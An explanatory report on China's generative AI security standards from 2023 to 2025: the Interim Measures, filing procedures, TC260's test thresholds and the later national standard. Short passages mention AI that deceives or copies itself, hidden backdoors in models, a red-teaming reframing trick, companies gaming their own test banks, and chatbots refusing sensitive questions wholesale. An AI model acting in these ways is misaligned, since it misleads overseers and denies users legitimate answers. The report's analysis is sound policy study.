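# China's security standards for generative AI and its AI standardization guidelines, 2023 to 2025

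## 2023: a regulation that needed a test

China's security standards for generative AI set out how companies should check a model's training data and test its answers before offering it to the public. They exist because of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures require many public services to undergo a security assessment but do not explain how to carry one out. A standards committee known as TC260 provided a method in February 2024, and a revised version became a national standard in 2025. In June 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which leads industrial policy for AI, and three other bodies set out a broader plan for AI standards.

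### What the Interim Measures require

The CAC released a draft for public comment in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). The draft required providers to ensure that both training data and generated content were "true and accurate". Sheehan (2023) thought this a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. The final version, which took effect on 15 August, was much less restrictive.

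The regulation covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API). It does not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", in AGORA's unofficial English text. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, advocates terrorism, or promotes ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". Providers must also take steps against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

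Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources and not infringe intellectual property. Using personal information requires the person's consent or another legal basis. Providers must also "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data", including its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Where people label the data by hand, Article 8 requires providers to write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and spot-check their work.

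None of these duties has a numerical standard. The April draft allowed no false material. By replacing its guarantee with "effective measures", the regulators wrote a rule that a company could plausibly obey, but they gave no way of telling whether it had. A large training set contains billions of sentences scraped from the web, and some of them will break Chinese content law. The rule doesn't specify whether one such sentence in a thousand, or one in twenty, makes the whole set unacceptable, or how many labelled items a spot check must cover. Article 14 requires providers who discover illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. This implies that models will sometimes produce such content, but the article sets no failure rate at which a model is unfit to launch.

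The largest gap is in Article 17, which applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Interim Measures do not define. Providers of these services "shall carry out security assessments in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms with the authorities. China already had rules on security assessments for such online services, but Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* cites lawyers who found the new assessment notably more stringent, requiring more detailed information and more time. The old rules were therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot company would have to show. Under Article 16, government departments are to write further rules or guidelines, sorted by type and grade of service, which suggests that the drafters expected the detail to come later.

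The Chinese term *anquan* means both security and safety, so translators have to choose. The official English title of the 2025 national standard uses "security requirements", while *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "safety requirements" for the same words. A "security assessment" under Article 17 is largely about what the model was trained on and whether it will produce subversive, obscene or discriminatory text when a user asks for it, so the term can mislead English readers who associate "security" with hackers and stolen passwords.

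### Filing and registration

Article 17 ties the assessment to an existing procedure called algorithm filing (*beian*). China's regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, had created an online registry for algorithms that can influence public opinion. Developers submit a security assessment report and information on how they train and deploy an algorithm, including the datasets. The public can see a limited version of the filing. Providers of recommendation algorithms file after launch, within ten working days of starting the service, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide to the procedures for local companies.

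Generative AI services go through a second procedure, which the guide calls large-model filing, and this one comes before launch. The company obtains a form from the CAC's office in its province and assesses its own service. It then submits a security assessment report, its labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It must also supply test accounts, some with the extra content filters on and some with them off, so that officials can see how the model behaves without them. The provincial office reviews the papers and runs its own tests. If the service fails, the company changes the model or the paperwork and tries again. If it passes, the file goes to the central CAC for another review of both the papers and the technology. The company receives a filing number only after that review.

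Registration is a lighter procedure than filing, for products built on someone else's model. A public travel app that calls an already filed model through an API registers instead of filing, provided the app has the public-opinion properties of Article 17. The Guangzhou guide exempts the app from the security assessment report because the model's developer has already had the model assessed, but most of the other required documents are the same. The sources differ slightly on who approves a registration. The guide describes one path to the central CAC for both procedures, whereas the CAC's figures, as summarised in MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025), count registrations as completed with local regulators.

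A single product can need more than one of these. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, give the example of a product with a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. The model goes through generative AI filing, and the two algorithms go through algorithm filing. They call this "dual filing". As worded, however, Article 17 also requires the generative service itself to be entered in the algorithm registry.

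The name "filing" suggests a notification rather than a licence, and the Interim Measures mention administrative permits separately, in Article 23. But Chinese lawyers have not settled whether filing is a licence, even for the older algorithm filing procedure. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, describes the legal nature of that procedure as disputed and the limits of what companies must submit as unclear. For generative AI, Zhang calls the assessment before launch a licensing requirement, the first in the world for such services. Calling it a licence seems right in substance because, according to the Guangzhou account of the steps, a company that fails the review gets no filing number.

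Zhang also argues that the Interim Measures as a whole are lenient and signal support for the industry. The two views are compatible because a licence's strictness depends on the test a provider must pass, and no one had published that test in the summer of 2023. The first 11 providers still passed on 31 August 2023, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, about six weeks before TC260 published a draft of its requirements.

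Companies had reason to want the rules spelled out. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator (Apple, according to Zhang) told developers it was removing ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the licences needed in China. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) say nearly 100 apps were removed. They regard algorithm filing and the security assessment as the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

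### Who writes the standards, and what force they have

The CAC supervises generative AI services and handles their filings, but it does not usually write technical standards. Under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), committees of interested parties draft recommended national standards, and the government's standardization authority issues them. The committee for cybersecurity is TC260, which in 2023 was still called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee. The authority is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). SAMR and SAC are both listed as issuers on the cover of SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the national standard that grew out of TC260's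 work.

MIIT sets industry standards for manufacturing and telecommunications, as ministries may do in their own fields where no recommended national standard exists. Its main interest in AI is promoting the industry, but it also co-signed the Interim Measures and works with TC260 on AI security standards.

The regulator, the committee and industry are less separate than this division of labour implies. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and Xiaomi, for example, helped draft TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) alongside a data and technology centre of the CAC. Companies that must pass the assessments thus help write the guidance.

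The documents themselves come in several ranks:

| Document | Who issues it | Formal legal force | Generative AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice guide (TC260-PG) | TC260's secretariat | None; it offers guidance | TC260-PG-20233A on labelling, August 2023 |
| Technical document (TC260-) | TC260 | None of its own | TC260-003 on security requirements, February 2024 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAMR and SAC | The state "encourages" adoption | GB/T 45654-2025 on security requirements |
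| Mandatory national standard (GB) | SAMR and SAC, with State Council approval or authorisation | Compulsory | GB 45438-2025 on labelling |

Only the last of these is binding on everyone in its own right. Companies may not provide a service that fails a mandatory standard, and those that do face civil liability, administrative penalties and a mark on their credit record. Practice guides and technical documents are not on the Standardization Law's list of standards, which runs from national standards to those companies write for themselves.

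A technical document can be issued faster than a national standard because it doesn't require an open call for organisations to help draft it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports in *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* that TC260 chose this lower form in 2024 because companies urgently needed something to comply with.

A document without legal force can still determine whether a product launches. Recommended standards are not legally enforceable, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) explains, but regulators widely refer to them when judging whether a company has met its legal duties. For generative AI, this happens during filing. The provider must provide an assessment under Article 17, the official reviewing it needs criteria to judge it by, and TC260's are the obvious choice. A company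 could in principle devise its own method, but it would have to persuade a provincial office and then the central CAC to accept it, while its competitors submit the expected report.

The Guangzhou checklist requires applicants to submit blocked keywords and test questions. Neither appears in the Interim Measures, but both are part of TC260's method.

SESEC goes further, saying that the Interim Measures require an assessment that follows TC260's document. That overstates the law, since the Measures are seven months older than the document and refer only to "relevant state provisions". 贾 is more careful in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, writing that the technical document is not mandatory and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors understand and use it.

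Adopting a recommended standard is voluntary, but the standard can also bind a company in a more ordinary way. Chinese companies must disclose which standards they follow, and under the law that the National People's Congress revised in 2017, a company is liable if its service falls short of a standard it has publicly claimed to meet.

### The labelling guide of August 2023

TC260 first addressed a smaller part of the Interim Measures, the labeling rule in Article 12. It requires providers to label generated images, video and similar content as set out in an earlier regulation on synthetic media, the deep synthesis provisions of 2022. Those provisions require a "conspicuous label in a reasonable position" where content might mislead the public. On 8 August 2023, TC260 issued a draft practice guide on how large a conspicuous label must be. It accepted comments only until 11 August, according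 to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). TC260 issued the final version, TC260-PG-20233A, on 25 August, ten days after the Interim Measures took effect.

Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content New Guidelines Released in China* (2023) describes the guidelines' technical requirements. An image or video must carry a notice such as "Generated by AI", preferably in a corner, that fills at least 0.3% of the screen or is at least 20 pixels tall. Images, video and audio must also contain a hidden watermark that software can detect and that includes at least the provider's name. Any five seconds of an original generated video must contain the complete watermark, as must any ten seconds of audio, so that short clips remain traceable. Files must also have metadata recording the provider, the time and an identification number for the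 content.

This text was a practice guide, the lowest-ranking kind of standards document, and it was unclear at the time how regulators would enforce it. In 2025 the government issued a mandatory standard, the highest rank, on the same subject, and it took effect on 1 September. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the lettering on an image or video must now be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side. On an ordinary high-definition video that is 54 pixels, up from 20 under the guide. Metadata is still compulsory, but the hidden watermark is now optional.

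The guide mattered before 2025, however. In October 2023 TC260 published its draft security requirements for generative AI, which referred providers to the August guide for labelling. The draft also called for an assessment of every provision, with a separate conclusion on each, so a company applying to launch a chatbot would have to report on details such as caption size.

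## October 2023 to February 2024: the first security requirements and their thresholds

TC260 published a draft of its security requirements on 11 October 2023 and took comments until 25 October, according to the South China Morning Post. The draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), required a source of training data to be blacklisted if more than 5% of its content was illegal or unhealthy. The Interim Measures had set no such limit.

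The final text, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), is numbered TC260-003 and dated 29 February 2024. CSET published an English translation, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in April. The document lists 35 drafting organisations, including state bodies such as the China Electronics Standardization Institute and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, universities such as Tsinghua and Fudan, and AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu, iFlytek, Zhipu AI, Baichuan and SenseTime. The last five already had approved chatbots when the draft came out, so they had been through a government review before they helped write the requirements.

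### What changed between the draft and the final text

TC260 kept the 31 risks and all the pass rates almost unchanged but softened several other requirements. The draft said that answers "shall not contain erroneous content", a requirement no language model could have met. The final version calls for providers to use technical measures to reduce errors. The CAC had similarly softened its "true and accurate" requirement a few months earlier. TC260 also dropped daily time limits for children, a special consent rule for faces and other biometric data, and a duty to file again after an important model update, though providers must still repeat their own assessment after such an update.

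The committee also added duties that were not in the October draft. Providers had to assess the supply chain behind their computing systems, suspend users who repeatedly asked for banned content, keep backups, and separate the computers used for training from those that run the service. A new paragraph on long-term risks mentioned AI that deceives people or copies itself.

### The duties, from raw data to users

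The 5% rule became two checks. Before collecting from a source, a provider must assess the source's content and may not collect it if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy. After collecting, the provider must check the material and may not train on it if the share is above 5%. TC260 does not say how many items a provider must examine in each source. The term "illegal and unhealthy information" comes from China's rules on online content, which list 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types.

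Providers must use several sources for each language and each type of data, such as text or video, and must document each source. They need a licence for open-source data, a contract and the seller's commitments on quality for purchased data, a collection record for scraped data, and users' authorisation for their own inputs. Providers may not scrape web pages that forbid it through the robots protocol, a standard way for websites to turn away automated crawlers. They also may not use information that Chinese cybersecurity laws, regulations or policy documents require networks to block. The draft mentioned only laws, and Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* says that adding policies makes the rule more ambiguous.

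The provider then filters all the data using keywords, human spot checks and classification models trained to recognise banned content. The 5% limit therefore applies to the data before filtering, and the finished training set must contain a smaller share of banned content.

The provider must appoint a person responsible for copyright and other intellectual property, look for the main infringement risks before training, and discard infringing data. TC260 repeats the Interim Measures' rule that personal information requires consent or another legal ground, and adds that consent for sensitive information must be separate. The Chinese text of this rule uses *huozhe* ("or"), but CSET's translation has "and", which would make consent necessary in every case.

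The provider must train its annotators, the people who label data by hand, and they must pass its examination. The same person may not both label and review on the same task. TC260 distinguishes functional labels, used to train a model to do a job well, from safety labels, used to train it to recognise the 31 risks. A reviewer must approve every safety label. For functional labels, the provider samples each batch and must discard the whole batch if it finds illegal or unhealthy content.

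A company that builds its service on someone else's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, must use one that the developer has filed with the regulator. The draft had applied this requirement even to research and development. Geopolitechs thought the clause could hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Llama 2, an American model whose weights anyone could download. According to Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, some lawyers read the clause as a ban on foreign models, while others thought a company could still get approval if it retrained the model enough and showed that the result complied.

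The supply chain clause covers chips, software, tools and computing power. In it, TC260 asks providers to focus on whether supply is continuous and stable, which suggests more concern about being cut off from supply than about hidden faults in the equipment. TC260 also recommends, but does not require, chips with secure boot, which checks for tampering at start-up.

Providers must give users an easy way to stop them from training on what users type. TC260 suggests placing the option no more than four clicks from the main screen. Geopolitechs describes this as lighter than the draft, which required an agreement with the user as well as the option. The difference may be small in practice, because the final text still requires authorisation records for any user input used in training.

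Providers must also screen what users type. If someone enters illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, or is obviously trying to make the model produce it, the provider must take measures such as suspending the service. Human monitors must watch for problems, in numbers that suit the size of the service.

### The 31 risks

An appendix sorts the risks into five groups. A provider uses them to write its labelling rules, its blocked keywords and its test questions.

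| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Content questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the state's image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | None set | 20 |
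| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | None set | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in, for example, medicine or counselling | None set | 20 |

Most of these risks would be familiar to a company anywhere, but the first group is the most distinctively Chinese, and its wording is so broad that providers have to guess where the limits are. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions produced with help from an organisation central to drafting the later national standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity". In some, academic research or public art counts as possible terrorism or extremism.

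The keyword library should hold at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. The provider also needs three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions and tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering at least the first two groups of risks. The third has at least 500 questions that the model should answer. TC260 recommends updating the questions monthly.

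These sizes are recommendations. The Chinese text uses *yi* ("should") for them, although CSET's English translation uses "shall" for some. A company with 8,000 keywords could therefore still report that it meets all the requirements. The pass rates are mandatory and use *ying* ("shall").

### One assessment, worked through

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on 10 million documents. Its staff draw 4,000 at random and read them. At least 96% must be free of all 31 risks, so no more than 160 may fail. The company then uses keywords and classification models to check at least a tenth of the data, or one million documents. At least 98% of these must pass, so no more than 20,000 may fail. The 98% threshold is probably not harder to meet, since the company can check the data with the same software it used to clean it.

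The company then tests the chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 questions from the content bank, with people judging the answers. It repeats the test using keywords to check the answers, and again using a classification model. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the banned risks, so up to 100 in a sample of 1,000 may contain one. That is generous for a regime known for strict censorship, but the allowance appears to apply before output filters remove anything, because TC260 defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing.

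Finally, the company asks the chatbot 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the first set and no more than 15 of the second.

| Test | Minimum sample | Failures allowed | Standard error at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 160 (4%) | 0.3 points |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 2% of the sample | Close to zero for large data sets |
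| Answers, in each of three checks | 1,000 questions | 100 (10%) | 0.95 points |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | 15 answered (5%) | 1.3 points |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | 15 refused (5%) | 1.3 points |

The standard error is the typical gap between a sample's result and the true rate caused only by chance in which items are drawn. For a sample of *n* items and a true failure rate *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 answers and a true rate of 10%, it is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points.

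This makes results near a limit partly a matter of luck. A chatbot that answers 11% of a large question bank badly should fail, but it would pass a check of 1,000 answers about one time in six. A chatbot with a true rate of 9% should pass, but it would fail about one time in eight. TC260-003 does not stop a company from drawing a new sample after a bad result, and with four tries, the chatbot at 11% would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once. The check on training data is much more reliable, since a data set with 5% bad items would pass only about twice in a thousand attempts.

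(These figures assume a bank much larger than the sample. If the company draws 1,000 questions from a bank of only 2,000, the sampling error shrinks by about 30%, and for 300 out of 500 by nearly 40%.)

### Companies write their own exam

The provider, or an assessor it hires, writes the questions, which is a much bigger problem than sampling error. The recommended minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can distribute the other 870 of the 2,000 as it likes. TC260 asks for a "representative" question bank but does not set a level of difficulty. Two companies could both report 95% after asking their chatbots very different questions, so their scores can't be compared.

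A chatbot can also pass while failing completely on one risk, because the 90% threshold applies to all the answers together. If it gave banned answers to all 50 questions about subverting the state and answered the other 1,950 perfectly, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 bad answers, far below the limit of 100.

Bit Wise, writing about a later draft that kept these tests, points out that they consist of simple questions and answers. They do not include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards. A chatbot could refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen protests but answer when the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation, to use Bit Wise's invented example.

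A common set of questions would make companies' test results comparable. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) provides one for Chinese language models, built from the same list of risks, and criticizes existing Chinese tests for using overly simple prompts. TC260-003 does not require companies to use a shared benchmark, so the main protection against easy tests is that officials run their own during filing.

### Why a chatbot may not refuse everything

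A company worried about political mistakes can easily avoid them by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. A refusal contains no subversion or discrimination, so a chatbot that refused every question would do extremely well on the content test and score 100% on the questions it should refuse. It would fail only on the bank of questions it should answer.

TC260 doesn't explain why it included this question bank. The questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A cautious company would be most tempted to block these subjects entirely. When the South China Morning Post asked Chinese chatbots in 2023 whether Taiwan is part of China, some refused to answer and ended the conversation. The Chinese government has an official answer to that question and presumably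 wants chatbots to give it.

The test makes developers' work harder because a list of forbidden words is no longer enough. A chatbot has to discuss the Communist Party's history when a student asks about it, but refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. Specialised models are allowed to leave questions outside their field unanswered. For example, a medical chatbot need not answer questions about geography, but its developer should then add them to the bank of questions to refuse.

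The 5% limit on refusals applies only to the bank of questions that a model should answer. Press accounts have sometimes made it sound broader. A Financial Times article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* says models should not reject more than 5% of the questions put to them, and The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* describes the limit similarly. Companies decide which questions go into the bank, so the limit is compatible with the same Financial Times article's finding that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about 4 June 1989.

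### The report and its signatures

Besides these scores, the company must record one of three results for every provision on training data, models, security measures, keywords and question banks. "Conforms" requires supporting evidence, and "not applicable" requires a reason, such as that a text-only service has no images to label. "Does not conform" requires an explanation, but the company can still show that a different measure achieves the same effect or set out a plan for meeting the requirement later.

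The report then gives an overall conclusion. The service fully meets the requirements if every result is "conforms" or "not applicable", partially meets them if some provisions fail, and meets none if every provision fails. Recommended provisions don't count. A company with one minor shortcoming therefore gets the same label as one that fails nearly everything. TC260-003 does not specify whether a partial result is good enough for filing, so officials have to read the details and decide.

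When a company carries out the assessment itself, at least three people must sign the report. One is the company's legal representative. Another is the person in charge of the overall assessment, who must be a senior manager or the head of cybersecurity. The third is the person in charge of the legal part of the assessment, who must be a senior manager or the head of legal affairs. A legal representative who also holds one of those posts may sign in both capacities, with a note explaining this. The signatures make it difficult for senior managers to blame a false report on junior engineers.

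### Long-term risks without a test

One sentence in the general provisions near the start of TC260-003 deals with risks that have little to do with content control. It tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also asks them to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

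The requirements include no test for the sentence in chapter 4 about self-replication and weapons. Neither is among the 31 risks, and the question banks need not cover them. A provider doesn't have to record whether it conforms to the sentence, because the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. It could therefore ignore the sentence and still truthfully report that it fully meets the requirements.

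In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024), a researcher at the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, also noted the lack of concrete testing requirements. But Ng thought regulators could use the system to address such risks if they became worried about them. For example, the CAC could ask companies to include in their assessments a test of whether a model helps people develop biological weapons.

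## May 2024 to November 2025: the standardization guidelines and the national standards

TC260-003 covered one kind of product and, apart from its sentence on long-term risks, mostly one kind of harm. While TC260 was finishing it, MIIT was planning standards for the whole AI industry, from chip interfaces to smart farming. MIIT's science and technology department released draft guidelines for comment in January 2024. MIIT issued the final guidelines jointly with the CAC, the SAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. They are dated 5 June 2024 and were published on 2 July. The guidelines replaced a 2020 version, according to SESEC's *China Issues the Revised AI Standard System*.

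### A plan for AI standards

The guidelines set out which standards officials and industry should write, but set no requirements for AI products. The final text, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), divides the work into seven parts. Three cover the technology: basics such as terminology and testing, supporting resources such as data and chips, and key techniques such as large models and agents. Another covers products and services, including robots and vehicles. Two cover the use of AI, one in manufacturing and one in sectors such as finance and healthcare. The last covers safety and governance.

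The January draft, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), had only six parts. It listed manufacturing as one of the industry applications, alongside smart homes. The final version gives manufacturing its own part, called "empowerment of new-style industrialization", and leaves out smart homes. MIIT also dropped a goal for at least 60% of standards projects to concern key technologies and applications.

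The short text on safety and governance hardly changed. Safety standards are to cover data, algorithms, models, networks, testing and the labelling of AI content. Governance standards are to cover robustness, traceability, fairness, explainability and ethical review. TC260's requirements for chatbots fit easily under the safety heading. The text does not mention the long-term risks in TC260-003, such as self-replication and help with weapons.

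The guidelines set three numerical targets for 2026, and officials have since announced some large numbers that seem to beat them.

| Target for 2026 | Official count | Do they measure the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 new national and industry standards | Nearly 200 "key" AI standards (MIIT, August 2026) | No. The count has no start date and does not specify the type of standard |
| Over 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards | None in the August or November announcements | – |
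| Participation in at least 20 international standards | 78 led by China (SAMR, November 2026) | Not quite. Leading is more than participating, but the count has no start date and may include unfinished work |

An MIIT vice minister gave the first count, which *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports as the total "so far". The Chinese report, Xinhua's *我国已成功研制近200项人工智能关键标准* (2026), is no more specific. Many of these standards are probably old, since MIIT's AI standards committee already had a database of 200 domestic standards in 2025, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

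Securities Times' *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* gives a better figure for the first target. The SAC said in June 2026 that it had issued more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025. That count excludes industry standards and everything from the second half of 2024, so China has probably passed 50.

Of the 78 international standards, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and 49 are for particular sectors, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). According to Wang's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), this work takes place at the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Even if only some of the 78 are new, the target of 20 was low. If SESEC is right that a company counts once it takes part in official sessions publicising the standards, the target for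 companies was low too.

### From technical document to national standard

On 17 May 2024, less than three months after TC260-003 came out, TC260 published a draft national standard based on it. SAMR and SAC issued the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, but the text did not appear on TC260's website until 30 June. The standard took effect on 1 November, so companies outside the drafting group had four months to prepare. That group had grown from 35 organisations to 41 and included DeepSeek, MiniMax and the phone maker Oppo.

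The new standard ranks higher than TC260-003 but is still a recommended standard. Its introduction connects it to the licensing process more explicitly than the draft did. The draft was intended for companies assessing themselves and as "a reference" for the authorities. The final version says that it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, and it also lists outside assessors as intended users.

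| Provision | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft, May 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to long-term risks | Yes | No | No |
| Foundation model must be a filed one | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on training with information that networks must block | Yes | No | No |
| Misuse that leads to suspension | Three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets the number | Provider sets the number |
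| Assessment report with three signatures | Yes | No | No |
| Supply chain assessment | Required | Required | No |
| Chips with secure boot | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| At most 5% banned content per data source | Required | Required | Required |
| At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks | Required | In a reference appendix | Required |
| Pass rates for filtered data and refusals | Required | In a reference appendix | In a reference appendix |
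| Regular checks for backdoors | No | No | Required |
| Rules for models that run on a user's device | No | No | Required |
| Assessment methods | Mainly sampling tests | Mainly sampling tests | Methods for 22 items |

### What TC260 removed

Most of the deletions came in the May 2024 draft. The draft removed the sentence on long-term risks, although that sentence had never come with a test and required almost nothing of companies. Neither the draft nor the final standard explains this or any other deletion.

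Dropping the rule on filed models could matter more to companies, because some lawyers had read it as a ban on building services on foreign models. A company that adapts an unfiled model would still have to take its own service through the full filing, because the lighter registration procedure is only for applications that call a filed model.

The ban on blocked information had applied regardless of what the information contained. The remaining rules concern content and permission: the 5% limit, the filtering, and respect for websites that refuse crawlers. A harmless article on a blocked foreign site may therefore be usable under the new standard, though other laws may still prevent this. Providers who use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but TC260 gives no ratio. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

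TC260 still included the supply chain and chip clauses in the main text of the May 2024 draft, but the final standard omits both. The closest remaining requirements are to audit development frameworks and code for vulnerabilities and to keep backups.

The final version also dropped some smaller protections. The draft required companies to give annotators enough time for each task, and the final version does not. The draft also directed companies to check their data for the main copyright and other intellectual property risks before training, and to leave out data that infringed. It recommended publishing a summary of the training data affected by such rights. The final standard instead has a general rule against infringing other people's lawful rights.

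CSET's introduction to its translation of TC260's final text describes the new version as more detailed on copyright. That is true of the assessment methods, which call for an interview with the person in charge of intellectual property and for test questions put to the service. But those questions test the model's output, while the deleted duty concerned its training data.

### What TC260 added

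A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained a model to show when it receives a particular input. Until then, the model may act normally in every ordinary test. The draft mentioned backdoor attacks only as something to watch for in user input. The final standard requires providers to regularly inspect the model itself and deal with any backdoor they find, for example by further training.

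To check this requirement, an assessor confirms that the company has a technical plan for finding and handling backdoors and records of having used it. TC260 specifies no detection method or success rate, so a weak search that finds nothing would pass.

A provider can monitor a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but a model on a phone or other device may work without a connection. The rules for on-device models therefore require users to activate the service through official channels. The device must keep safety logs and have a security module that screens the model's output with tools such as keyword lists. When the device goes online, the provider updates the keywords and sends security patches. Users who ignore a major model update for a long time must receive several reminders.

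TC260 also suggests a new kind of question bank, consisting of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". This partly provides the red teaming that Bit Wise found missing from the earlier tests. However, the bank is only one example of how a company might make its model safer during training, and the final test does not have to use it. The standard also does not forbid a company from training its model on the questions it later uses for the final test, which would make the model look safer than it is.

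The largest addition is in the appendix on assessment methods, which grew from four pages in CSET's translation of the draft to 25 in its translation of the final version. It covers 22 items, and for each it sets out what to check, what the assessor should find and how to reach a verdict. For example, the assessor has to switch off the use of a user's input for training and confirm that the setting works.

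The verdicts are stricter than before. Under TC260-003, a company that failed a provision could argue that another measure had the same effect, or promise to comply later. Now an item is non-compliant if any expected result is missing, apart from three optional points. One of these, whether the rules for safety annotation cover all 31 risks, was compulsory in the draft.

Some of the sampling tests also changed. The draft required a manual check of 4,000 items from all the training data together. The final version requires 4,000 of each type, so a company that trains on text, images, audio and video has to check 16,000. The minimum number of answers a company has to test falls from 3,000 to 2,000, because the two software checks, by keyword and by classification model, have become one.

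The test for personal information is new and looks far harsher than the one for banned content. The assessor draws 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. A single exception fails the test, while the test for banned content allows 160 in a sample of the same size. If a share *q* of all items breaks the privacy rule, the chance of drawing none is (1 − *q*)⁴⁰⁰⁰. That is about 2% if one item in 1,000 breaks the rule, and 67% if one in 10,000 does.

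Web text contains many names, and no company can ask everyone for consent, so the result will depend mostly on how broadly the assessor interprets "another legal basis". CSET's translation again has "and" in the main clause, where the Chinese text of TC260-003 had "or", but it has "or" in the assessment method. That supports the more lenient reading, in which consent is only one of the options.

### Which thresholds are requirements

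An appendix to a Chinese standard is either normative, which makes it part of the requirements, or marked "for reference", which means it only gives information or advice. Both appendices of GB/T 45654, which contain the list of 31 risks and all the assessment methods, are for reference.

The 5% limit on each data source and the 90% threshold for answers are in the main text, so a company that claims to follow the standard has to meet them. TC260 moved the 90% threshold to a reference appendix in the May 2024 draft but made it a requirement again in the final version. The other numbers are only advice, including the sizes of the keyword library and question banks and the pass rates for filtered data and refusals.

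In practice the two kinds of text are hard to separate, because the 90% threshold means little without the list of risks and the test method in the appendices. A company could in theory write 50 easy questions and report a score of 95%, but an official would have good reason to reject the result.

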